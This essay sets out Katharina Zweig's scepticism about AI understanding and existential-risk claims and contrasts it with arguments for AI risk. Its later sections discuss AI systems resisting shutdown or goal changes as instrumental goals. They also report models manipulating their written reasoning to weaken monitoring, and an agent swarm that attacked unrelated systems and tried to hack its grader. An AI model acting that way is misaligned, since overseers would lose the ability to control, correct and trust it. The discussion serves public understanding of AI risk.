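# Katharina Zweig's skepticism of superintelligence, AGI and existential-risk narratives

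## Katharina Zweig and her work on algorithmic decisions

Katharina Zweig is a professor of computer science at RPTU in Kaiserslautern, Germany, and a widely read German author on artificial intelligence. She denies that language models understand or judge as people do, rejects the fear that AI will kill us, and insists that a person must be accountable for what a machine does. Those who warn of superintelligence disagree with her about how much a machine has to understand before it becomes dangerous, and about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that software already causes. Her views grew out of narrower work on software that scores and sorts people.

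A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so to produce text. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps on a person's behalf. Kreowski and Krieger, writing for the German computer professionals' association FIfF, describe two camps that formed early in AI research. The larger works on weak AI, systems that do particular tasks, and a much smaller one promotes strong AI, a machine with a mind or general intelligence like a human's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do every intellectual task a human can, whether or not it has a mind. A superintelligence would far exceed humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known book on the idea, and its German publisher compares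 humanity's position under such a machine to that of gorillas today, whose future depends on us. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

### From networks to decisions about people

Zweig studied biochemistry and bioinformatics in Tübingen, began a doctorate on complex networks in 2003 and became a professor in Kaiserslautern in 2012. She writes on her laboratory's website that her present subject grew out of wondering why network research needed about sixty formulas for ranking the members of a network by importance. She concluded from a colleague's work that the right formula depends on what travels through the network, so information, a flu virus and help between friends each call for a different one. Someone who does not know the social process cannot interpret the result, even if a computer calculated it carefully.

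She extended the question to data science in general and in 2017 renamed her group the Algorithm Accountability Lab. Algorithmic accountability means holding identifiable people responsible for decisions that software makes or prepares. Zweig also designed a degree course in socioinformatics, the study of software together with the people who build and use it. She co-founded the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, and from 2018 to 2020 she sat on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on artificial intelligence, which was made up of members of parliament and outside experts.

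At the commission's opening session, the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, predicted that AI would write poetry and would reward and punish. Zweig turned the speech into a rhyme for her lectures, including *KI als Dichter und Richter?* ("AI as poet and judge?", 2019). In a handout for the commission, the Algorithm Accountability Lab sorted public worries in the same way. People fear that AI will replace them even in the most human activities, and that it will make decisions about them. The lab did not list extinction among these worries. Zweig's research deals with the second fear.

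The subjects of Zweig's books for general readers have changed with the technology. *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* (2019), "An algorithm has no tact", is a citizen's guide to software that evaluates people. MIT Press published the English translation, *Awkward Intelligence* (2022). In *Die KI war's!* (2023), "The AI did it!", Zweig examines cases where such software failed and asks what reasons a person may demand for an automated decision. *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* (2025), "Does the AI know that it knows nothing?", covers language models and AI agents, which she argues do not understand what they write.

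In a January 2026 podcast of the BSI, the German cybersecurity office, Zweig said she would have called her 2019 book *Entseelte Entscheidungen*, "soulless decisions". She had already used that title for a talk in February 2018 and another in Fulda that May, where she showed her audience two convicted offenders and asked which of them would reoffend.

### Why "the algorithm" is no answer

In computer science, an algorithm is a procedure that provably solves a clearly stated problem in finite time, such as sorting e-mails by date. Zweig uses an example from her own job to explain why calling a procedure an algorithm does not justify a decision based on it. She gives some students a final oral examination, and those who fail can no longer study computer science anywhere in Germany. She calculates the grade with a simple algorithm that adds up the marks for each topic and divides by the number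 of topics. The arithmetic is correct, but no student would accept it as the reason for a fail. If she had spent most of the hour on a topic the student knew well, that topic perhaps deserved double weight, and the algorithm would be unsuitable for grading that examination even though it calculated the average correctly.

Companies still give this non-answer. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson and his wife Jamie each applied for Apple's credit card. Software set his limit at about $1,000 and hers at about $50, although her credit score was higher. The couple spoke to six employees of Apple and its partner bank, Goldman Sachs. None could explain the difference, and each assured them that nobody was discriminating and that it was just the algorithm. Zweig objects that these employees vouched for the result when they could neither see the inputs nor explain the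 steps. She does not conclude that the software put women at a disadvantage. She adds that customers will hold whoever uses a system responsible, no matter who built it.

The appeal to the algorithm is even weaker for machine learning, because most learning methods are not algorithms in the strict sense. Zweig calls them heuristics, which are procedures that find a solution without guaranteeing that it is the best one. She illustrates this with a map of fifteen towns and the rule of always going next to the nearest unvisited town. The rule produces a round trip of just over 20 kilometres, although one of just over 15 exists. Checking every route is impractical, since twenty towns already allow more than 60 quadrillion. Learning software likewise searches for patterns in data with no guarantee of finding the best ones, and its developers decide what counts as a good pattern. YouTube once set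 itself a target of a billion viewing hours, so a recommendation rule counted as good if it kept people watching. Zweig writes that the intelligence in a heuristic lies with the programming team. She takes the same position in SAATKORN's 2026 podcast episode *Wie gefährlich ist KI im Recruiting*, where she says that we read intelligence into the machine although it has none.

The argument is stronger on responsibility than on ability. People chose the goal and the data, which is a good reason to hold them accountable, but this doesn't establish how capable the finished program is or whether its makers can foresee what it will do. Zweig grants that humans also use heuristics, such as farmers' weather rules, but she thinks they cope with the unexpected differently from software, which needs a fixed set of inputs and cannot react when one is missing. That is true of a credit-scoring program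 with required fields, but it describes a language model poorly, since a language model accepts free text and produces an answer even when half the information is missing.

### The chain of responsibilities

If the program cannot be held responsible for a decision, some person has to be, and that person may be hard to identify. To find them, Zweig uses what she calls the long chain of responsibilities, which she and two co-authors set out in a 2018 working paper. *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (Krafft and Zweig, 2019), a report for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, applies it to software that evaluates consumers. Tobias Krafft was her doctoral student.

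The chain begins with the people who collect data and decide which past outcomes the software should treat as the truth. Developers choose a learning method and a measure of quality for deciding when they have trained the system enough. A company or public authority then fits the system into its procedures, and finally an official, a judge or a recruiter acts on the number it produces. Zweig maintains that only two links in the chain require technical knowledge, and that common sense and public debate are enough for the rest. The length of the chain spreads responsibility across so many people that afterwards nobody can easily say whose decision went wrong.

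In another example, no one intended any harm. The Canadian company Winterlight Labs developed a speech test for early signs of Alzheimer's disease and trained the software on native speakers of one variety of English. Patients in that group paused to search for words, so the software learned to associate pauses with the disease. It later flagged healthy people who paused because they were less fluent in English. According to Krafft and Zweig, the problem became known only after the company had published its first results in a scientific journal.

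In other links, a technical setting contains a hidden moral choice. The Algorithm Accountability Lab's handout for members of parliament describes two imaginary hormones, "Sanftosan" and "Kriminolin", whose levels in the blood roughly separate criminals from innocent citizens. The reader draws a straight line between the two groups. Every possible line misjudges at least four people, and at least three different lines misjudge only four. Which line is best depends on whether it is worse to jail the innocent or to free the guilty, and more data cannot settle that. The jurist William Blackstone would let ten criminals go to spare one innocent person, while the handout presents the former US vice-president Dick Cheney as leaning the other way, so their lines are far apart.

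### COMPAS in numbers

The case that shook Zweig most is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its inputs include previous arrests, types of offence, age, sex, and answers to a questionnaire, including whether the person's parents or siblings broke the law and whether the parents divorced early. The software looks for traits that were common among people who reoffended and rare among those who did not, and assigns each new person to a risk class.

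The software's makers advertise that about 70 percent of its decisions are correct. Zweig and Krafft looked at what happened to the people it placed in the highest class. A little over 70 percent of those placed there for crime in general reoffended, but only about 25 percent of those placed there for violent crime went on to commit a violent crime, so the other 75 percent were false alarms. Their 2019 report cites an earlier study by Krafft that found a slightly higher rate of false alarms, 80 percent among people with a high violence score.

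A program can be right 70 percent of the time and still be wrong about three quarters of the people it flags. In an invented example, 140 of 1,000 offenders will commit a violent crime. The software flags 320 people, of whom 80 commit one and 240 do not, and it misses the remaining 60 who do. It is therefore wrong about 300 people and right about 700, or 70 percent. A rule that flagged nobody would be right about 860. Zweig herself writes that guessing from general reoffending rates would have been only slightly worse than COMPAS, and that everyone would at least have known it was guessing. She also cites colleagues who found that laypeople predict about as well as the software.

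A defender of COMPAS could object to the word "misjudgment", because the score does carry information about groups. In the invented example, one in four flagged people turns violent, compared with roughly one in eleven of the others. Zweig's comparison with car insurance is a good reply. Insurers also treat a new driver like previous drivers in the same class, but they do it to spread a financial cost over everyone in the class, and drivers can improve their class by driving well. In court, one person bears all the consequences of the classification and can do nothing about a parent's divorce.

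In the Deutsche Bank interview *In critical areas, AI does not work today*, given when her university was still called TU Kaiserslautern, Zweig says that predicting people's behaviour is beyond the state of research. Better software could resolve that objection, but not her objection to autonomous weapons. She says they violate the presumption of innocence and would be unacceptable to her even if 99.99 percent of their decisions were correct.

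### How much oversight, and for which systems

In the 2019 book, Zweig limits state inspection to software that decides about people, about resources that affect them, or about their chances to take part in society. She exempts software that blows defective screws off a conveyor belt or spreads fertiliser on a field. For the systems that remain, Krafft and Zweig propose a risk matrix whose two axes are the damage that wrong decisions can do, to individuals and to society as a whole, and how easily the person concerned can get a second assessment, by switching to another provider or by appealing to a human being. Oversight becomes stricter as the possible damage grows and as a second assessment becomes harder to get. The matrix has five classes, and each includes the requirements of the classes below it.

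| Class | What Krafft and Zweig ask for |
|---|---|
| 0 | No standing duties; an investigation afterwards if suspicion arises |
| 1 | An interface for testing the system from outside, and an account of how its output enters the decision |
| 2 | A full description of the input data, and quality claims that others can check |
| 3 | Enough access for a panel of experts, at least, to retrace and verify everything |
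| 4 | No learning system at all, unless a sufficiently large overall benefit is provable |

Personalised advertising for clothes belongs in class 0, because a bad suggestion does no harm and the customer can shop elsewhere. The Chinese citizen score, as Beijing planned it at the time, is at the opposite extreme, because it could do enormous damage and people have no alternative. A system can be a monopoly without being at that extreme. Some German states, for example, check income tax returns automatically, but a taxpayer who objects gets a human official.

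Damage to society can be invisible in any single case. A survey found that 35 percent of Ryanair passengers who declined to pay for a seat sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18 percent across airlines. This is an annoyance for the individual, but the Royal Aeronautical Society pointed out that in an evacuation separated families push towards each other, possibly against the flow, and slow everyone down. Testing can also dispel suspicions about a system. Zweig's group examined Google's search results around the 2017 federal election and found that they were not personalised enough to shut users into separate worlds of information.

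Krafft and Zweig admit that a system's position on the matrix depends on who places it, and that the Chinese government would place its own score differently. They therefore propose workshops in which everyone with a stake debates the placement. A version for an academic journal, by Krafft, Zweig and König (2022), matches the matrix to a wider set of instruments for holding operators accountable. The 2019 report defines its subject narrowly, as software that turns information about a person into a single number. An AI agent that books, buys and writes on someone's behalf does not fit that definition, although one can still ask how much damage it might do and who could reverse that damage.

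Strong AI is a small part of this work. In the 2019 book, it is the subject of the last of eleven chapters, "Die Sache mit der starken KI" ("The matter of strong AI"), after ten on data, learning methods and decisions about people. None of the 26 chapters of *Die KI war's!* is about strong AI. In that book, Zweig recalls the researchers of the 1950s who expected computers to soon understand human language and thought, and the disappointment that followed. She attributes the later successes to more data, better hardware and methods that essentially count which properties occur together, and she admits that she is still astonished by how well this works.

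## Her account of what language models can and cannot do

Zweig felt the same astonishment when she first tried ChatGPT. In *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* (2025) she recounts one of her first longer experiments, during the Christmas holidays of 2022. Her daughter refused to try it on her homework, which she wanted to do herself, but agreed to let it write a letter thanking her godmother, Franja, for a present. The letter was polite and included everything they had typed about the present, but it addressed Franja as *Sie*, the formal German "you", which the girl would never have used with her. Zweig asked for a version with the familiar *du*.

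Changing a German text from the formal *Sie* to the informal *du* means replacing each pronoun with its own counterpart (*Ihnen* becomes *dir*, *Ihre* becomes *deine*) and changing the verbs to match (*Sie haben* becomes *du hast*). Zweig was sceptical that ChatGPT could do this, but it made no mistakes. She writes that if a person had done it, she would have said they had understood her and credited them with good German and at least a minimum of intelligence. Most of the book deals with whether she should say the same of the machine.

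### Between mimicry and thought

Zweig sorts the experts into two camps. The smaller one regards everything a language model produces as statistics and calls such a program a stochastic parrot, meaning that it repeats patterns of words without understanding them. The larger camp sees the first signs of thought. Her example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked in June 2023 whether many reasonable people still held the parrot view after GPT-4. Altman has also said that GPT-4 can reason to some extent, and that within a few years a superintelligence might fix the climate, build a colony on Mars and discover all the laws of physics. Zweig notes that he has his own goals as the head of a company. She adds that the English word "reasoning" can mean anything from mathematical deduction to simply thinking something over, so it is unclear how much ability he is attributing to GPT-4.

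She nicknames the camps *Nachäffer*, people who ape others, and *Intelligenzbestien*, literally "beasts of intelligence" and colloquially very clever people. She chose animal words because animals communicate with each other and with us, yet researchers find it hard to tell how much animals understand and how much is learned behaviour. Zweig thinks people face the same difficulty with machines and need new methods to investigate it.

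Zweig's own view lies between the camps. She writes that language models have none of the promised abilities fully in the human sense, so they do not summarise, compare, understand or judge as a person does. But she also disagrees with the strict parrot camp, because the models have parts of these abilities. They often carry out a request as if they had understood it, correct mistakes the user would have missed, state true facts and divide a large task sensibly into smaller ones.

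Zweig proposes putting a tilde (~) before words such as "understand" when they describe what a computer does, because ordinary language has no verbs for doing only part of what "understand" means. In the natural sciences, the sign often means that two things are approximately the same, or the same up to a few factors. She writes that the computer ~understands her, ~summarises a text or writes an ~evaluation. She says none of these equals the human performance, though most are not extremely far from it.

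The notation reminds readers that a text that looks like a summary may not have been produced by summarizing. It is less useful for deciding when to rely on the machine, because every verb gets the same mark. ChatGPT ~rewrote the letter to Franja perfectly, and it also ~invented court cases for a lawyer. The tilde shows only that a machine did the work, but a user deciding whether to trust ChatGPT needs to know how often it fails at each task.

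Zweig describes the court cases early in the book, among other failures. The New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to help draft a filing, and it supplied precedents that did not exist. He hesitated when he could not find them but trusted the machine over himself, which cost his firm a $5,000 fine. ChatGPT also produced the false claim that the Australian politician Brian Hood had spent 30 months in prison for corruption that he had in fact exposed as a whistleblower. People usually call such errors hallucinations, but Zweig follows the psychologist Alessia McGowan and her colleagues in preferring "confabulation", because a hallucination is a disorder of perception, whereas a patient who confabulates makes up content and believes it at that moment. The term suits her account of reliability better than her account of understanding, since a person can confabulate and still understand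 what words mean.

Zweig says that these cases come from an older version, ChatGPT-3.5, which made relatively many mistakes. She found its successor, ChatGPT-4o, extremely impressive. In one of OpenAI's demonstration videos, a blind man asks the system to look out for a free taxi through his phone's camera, and it tells him when to wave. She also admits that she is no expert in linguistics or cognitive science, and that she chose the models and studies that seemed to her to form a coherent picture. Choosing sources this way is reasonable for a popular book, but it can make a disputed field look more settled than it is.

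### The room, the octopus and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

Zweig takes her readers through the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, which bears on whether anyone can tell from the outside if a machine understands. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are good enough that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he has not understood a word. Searle concludes that running the right program is not enough to make a computer understand anything, since a computer also manipulates symbols according to rules.

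The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics answer that this assumes what he set out to prove. Whoever is right, the argument can explain why a perfect letter to Franja doesn't settle whether ChatGPT understood the request. By the same reasoning, no other performance, good or bad, could settle it, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are flawless. So someone who relies on the Chinese room to deny that a machine understands cannot infer from it that the machine will make mistakes.

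In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised a thought experiment that does imply mistakes. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and write to each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is very good at statistics and learns which replies usually follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. Then the remaining islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Philosophers and computer scientists call this missing link between words and things the grounding problem. Bender and Koller concluded that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

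Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced useless replies. Later models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender of Bender and Koller can fairly say that these models have read many texts about bears, while the octopus had seen only two people's chatter, and that repeating other people's advice is still not understanding. But this defense gives up the prediction that made the octopus easier to test than the Chinese room. If enough text can make up for never having met a bear, we can no longer predict from a lack of understanding which questions the machine will get wrong. The comparison with the octopus is even weaker for models that also learn from images. The system that spots a free taxi connects the word "taxi" to something in front of a camera, which the octopus could never do.

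In a chapter on what language models cannot do "today", Zweig discusses the reversal curse, in which a model that can name a person's parent often fails to name that parent's child. She introduces it with the question of who knows the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, who is the actor Tom Cruise. *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, measured the problem by asking GPT-4 for the parents of the thousand most popular celebrities. GPT-4 named the right parent 79 percent of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child of the parent in each pair, GPT-4 was right only 33 percent of the time.

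The difference could have come from the data, since people write far more often about Tom Cruise's mother than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues therefore also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. They wrote some facts with the name first and others with the description first, each in many wordings. The larger GPT-3 model answered up to about 97 percent of test questions correctly when they followed the order used in training. In the opposite order it scored close to zero, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

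This fits Zweig's view that a model does only part of what a person does. Someone who can name Tom Cruise's mother usually also knows, at least after a moment's thought, that this woman has a son called Tom Cruise. GPT-4 could often retrieve the link in only one direction. But Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse the fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure came from how training had stored it.

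Later work reduced the reversal curse. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once in reverse with names kept intact, and the models did much better at reversed questions. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models handled reversals well when the facts were in the prompt, but badly when they had learned the facts through ordinary additional training. The gap narrowed when the researchers had a model write out the implications of the facts and added these to the training data. Although the reversal curse is good evidence that a language model's knowledge is organised differently from a person's, it therefore does little to show that the limit is permanent.

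### AGI and the fear of machines

Zweig defines AGI in the usual way, by the tasks a machine can do, but adds that it is thought such a machine would also have to develop consciousness. She does not say who thinks so or why, and her definition does not require it. She then names people who warn of such systems, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark.

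Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zweig reports that, according to the letter, AI systems could already compete with humans at general tasks. The English original is slightly more cautious, describing them as "now becoming human-competitive". She quotes its questions about whether we should develop non-human intelligences that might outnumber, outsmart and replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The signatories wanted a voluntary pause or, failing that, one imposed by governments. Zweig includes their assurance that they wanted to pause only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not all AI development. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both well-known AI researchers, were among the first to sign.

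In response to the letter, Zweig says that people called language models too dangerous to release long before GPT-4, and that they have considered AI dangerous for decades. She thinks this has more to do with humans than with the systems. To explain it, she goes back to the field's founders, who proposed in the 1950s that a machine could simulate every aspect of intelligence if someone described it precisely enough. They hoped that a carefully chosen group could make significant progress in one summer.

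By the 1980s, translation programs contained 50,000 to 80,000 hand-written rules and still produced sentences such as "That does not usually suit me in the stuff" for a German idiom meaning that something is very inconvenient. When a translation was wrong, it was hard to find the rule that needed fixing. Zweig compares the problem to telling a child not to eat sweets before lunch. The child replies that chocolate is not a sweet or, as her own son did, that muesli and a bread roll counted as lunch. She concludes that the founders' idea had failed, at least where humans have to describe the world to the machine.

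Language models extract patterns from text instead of following rules that people wrote down, so the failure of the rule-based programs is weak evidence of how far language models can go. Zweig also observes that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it, as happened with pocket calculators and with chess computers after 1997. This habit can lead people to underestimate machines, because each new ability looks mechanical once it is familiar.

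If people were already afraid of machines that could barely translate a sentence, we can learn little about GPT-4 from their fear of it. Those earlier fears don't show that GPT-4 or its successors are harmless either. To judge that, one has to look at what the systems do. Zweig herself points to a danger in what software can do. She told Deutsche Bank that her biggest worry is software that imitates people's voices and faces to attribute false statements to them.

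### No credit card for the agent

TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Humans Still Call the Shots* reports that Zweig, speaking publicly in Heilbronn in mid-November 2025, rejected the fear that AI will "kill us humans or take away our jobs". She said machines have no intelligence comparable to ours and cannot adapt to changing situations. She expects them to take over about 80 percent of routine processes, which have always taken up 20 percent of the time. If both figures hold, automation would free roughly 16 percent of working time, much less than most predictions of mass unemployment assume.

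Zweig's example of a machine that could not adapt was a complaints chatbot. She contacted it as a customer, and it asked for her phone number in the American format. When she explained that she was from Europe, where numbers look different, it told her to enter the last ten digits, which would have given the company a number it could not call. Its developers had not planned for a European customer. The bot did respond to her objection, and its suggestion sounded helpful, so ~understands is a good description of what it did. But the developers may also have built it to accept only ten digits, in which case a human employee with the same form would have been stuck too, though probably more aware of it. Zweig says she aims to prevent badly made software and to point out where people misuse well-made software, and the bot seems to have been badly made.

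In Heilbronn, Zweig advised her audience never to use AI to make decisions, predict risks or evaluate school essays. Her main reason is that such decisions are unreliable and often nobody can understand how the machine reached them. She also argues, as she long had about algorithms, that no one behind the technology could answer for the result, so a person has to take responsibility.

Zweig said that a language model grading an essay produces text that looks like an evaluation but does not express a value judgment. According to TUM Campus Heilbronn, she explained that training has taught the machine to measure features such as word choice and sentence length, which do not reflect the content. In an experiment she described, none of the machine's suggestions for improvement suited the essay. That result is a good reason for teachers to be careful, although the account gives neither the model's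 name nor the number of essays it graded. Her explanation is less convincing, because it fits older essay-scoring programs, which did count such features. A language model learns to predict text, and predicting how an argument continues often depends on what the argument is about, so even if the model grades badly, sentence length is unlikely to be the whole reason.

The book is best known for its advice on AI agents. Zweig imagines telling an agent that she wants to travel to Iceland on certain dates. The agent first determines what the trip requires, then makes the bookings one by one. She strongly advises against giving it a credit card. She argues that trusting it to take the right steps would require knowing that it can understand the customer and think about the task, and that it can do neither. The publisher's description, Schweitzer Online's *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?*, also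 warns of spectacular and perhaps even fatal failures of agents built on language models.

One can object that people trust many things that do not understand them. A passenger trusts an autopilot because engineers have tested it and a pilot can switch it off. Zweig's closing advice in Heilbronn was to use only AI systems whose quality one can check, and that standard does not require understanding. An agent with a long record of correct bookings, a spending limit and a button for the customer to confirm each payment could meet it, even if it understood nothing about Iceland. Her best reply would be that requests vary far more than flights do, so a good record with ordinary trips is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a customer with an unusual passport or a wheelchair. The complaint bot failed on such an exception. The strength of this reply depends on how well newer agents handle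 exceptions, and they have improved considerably since she wrote the book. Her caution is sensible for payments that cannot be reversed, but too broad as a rule for all agents and all purchases.

She did not revise any of this in her 2026 statements. In that year's SAATKORN episode she said that the machine has no intelligence, which goes further than the book, where she grants that language models do part of what people do when they understand, compare and judge.

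## Whether a machine must understand or be conscious to be dangerous

In Heilbronn, Zweig rejected the fear that AI will kill us and said that machines have no intelligence comparable to ours. A listener could easily take the second claim as the reason for the first. But people who warn of superintelligence can accept much of what she says about understanding, because their argument is about what a system would do in pursuit of a goal, whether or not it thinks or feels.

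### From almost any goal to a conflict with people

Karl von Wendt is one German advocate of this argument. He completed a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and writes novels about AI under the name Karl Olsberg. In a March 2024 interview for a technology assessment journal, he and Heil discuss how humanity could lose control of a machine. Von Wendt calls an AI uncontrollable if it makes its own decisions and can get around everything people do to correct or stop it. Such an AI might be more intelligent than we are, or it might just have spread through our technical infrastructure like a virus.

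Von Wendt compares the problem to building a house. The owner has to explain exactly what he wants, the contractor may prefer to do as little as possible for the money, and defects often appear only years later. Economists study such difficulties in principal-agent theory. Von Wendt thinks they are all worse with AI, because we understand it much less than we understand people and cannot sue it for damages.

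Suppose a system has a goal and can plan with a model of the world detailed enough to include itself. If someone switches it off, it will not reach the goal, so a plan that prevents this is better by the system's own measure than one that allows it, even if nobody programmed the system to want to survive. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch it if it's dead. The system will also not reach its current goal if someone changes that goal, so the same reasoning favors preventing the change. Writers on AI risk call staying switched on, keeping the same goal, and gaining power and influence "instrumental goals", because they help with almost any other goal.

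Nick Bostrom's well-known example is an AI that is given the task of making paperclips and escapes human control, so nobody can stop it. Von Wendt calls the example deliberately exaggerated, but says he could describe an extreme solution that destroys humanity's future for almost any goal. He cites Russell's warning that if we forget to mention a variable we care about, the machine may set it to an extreme value. For example, more computing power would help with most goals, and in the extreme case that could mean huge server farms all over the world and rapid global warming. One could forbid this particular outcome, but when industrialisation began, nobody knew that atmospheric carbon dioxide was a variable to watch.

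The argument also assumes that great intelligence does not bring good goals with it. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus et al., 2015), a discussion paper co-written by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, argues that a superintelligence could in principle have any goal, and that humane goals are a tiny subset of the possible ones. This point is weaker than it sounds, because developers train models on human writing and reward the behaviour they like, rather than picking goals at random. An advocate would answer that developers reward what looks good to them, which may differ from what is good wherever they cannot check.

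Russell has also helped to show that a machine need not resist being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues describe a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. On average, acting at once is worth 2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. If the person always decides this way, waiting is never worth less on average than acting at once or switching off, whatever the probabilities and values.

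A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, as long as the person judges well. If the robot is already certain of the action's value, it gains nothing by waiting, and if the person often decides wrongly, waiting can make things worse. So the danger depends on how a system represents its goal, and developers cannot yet guarantee that a trained language model will be unsure in this way.

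Von Wendt's argument also requires a system that plans. He said in 2024 that GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents in this sense, because they did not make long-term plans and follow them systematically. He feared that the critical phase could begin within the decade, and proposed that developers focus on specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that requires no instrumental goals.

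### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026, several people who build the most capable models said publicly that this phase was close or had begun. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that early results on reasoning models had convinced him one night in 2023 that he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes his judgment that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it.

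OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out while working on a problem. According to The AI Downside, Pachocki conceded that this is becoming less reliable, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki also expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within a few years. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling if necessary but cannot solve the problem alone.

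Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the probability at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

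Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and there is no record of past extinctions to check it against. His statement that his employer has no plan is better evidence, because he leads the work that would produce one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares some of Zweig's impatience with apocalyptic talk. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language that recalled religion or science fiction, though he thought real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for slower progress in AI capabilities. He still thinks the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting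 on bacteria. Zweig took a similar view of the 2023 letter, but Amodei no longer thinks that description fits the models.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and that were unrelated to its task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked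 computers.

The incident supports one half of von Wendt's argument better than the other, because it shows agents pursuing a goal by means that nobody authorised but does not show a drive to survive. Some of the agents gave themselves up, which is consistent with the theory, since it holds that staying switched on matters only as a means to the goal. Testing whether a single agent resists being switched off can therefore miss the danger.

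Amodei proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic has committed to the first of these. Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call for a slowdown within days, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Walsroder Zeitung's *Wie könnte KI uns töten?* (2026) mentions that 1,386 people working in AI had urged the US government in July to seek international control of automated AI systems.

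### Where consciousness comes in

In her 2025 book, Zweig reports the assumption that an AGI would also have to develop consciousness. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI experts, notes that AGI has no generally accepted definition and no test that would confirm it. Some definitions emphasise consciousness or the ability to set one's own goals, while others emphasise flexible thinking and independent learning.

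Von Wendt does not mention consciousness in his argument. He says AI does not "think" as we do, just as an aeroplane has no feathers and does not flap its wings. An AI that could not fry an egg, he argues, might still be good enough at manipulating people to get them to do what served its goal. Mannino and colleagues treat machine consciousness as a separate possibility that raises a different problem, that machines might suffer. They recommend that ethics committees like those for animal experiments oversee research likely to create such machines.

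Both sides can therefore agree that today's language models are not conscious and do not understand as people do, but they disagree about whether this limits the damage that such systems, or their successors, can do. Zweig's argument requires the further premise that a machine without human understanding will also lack the abilities that would make it dangerous.

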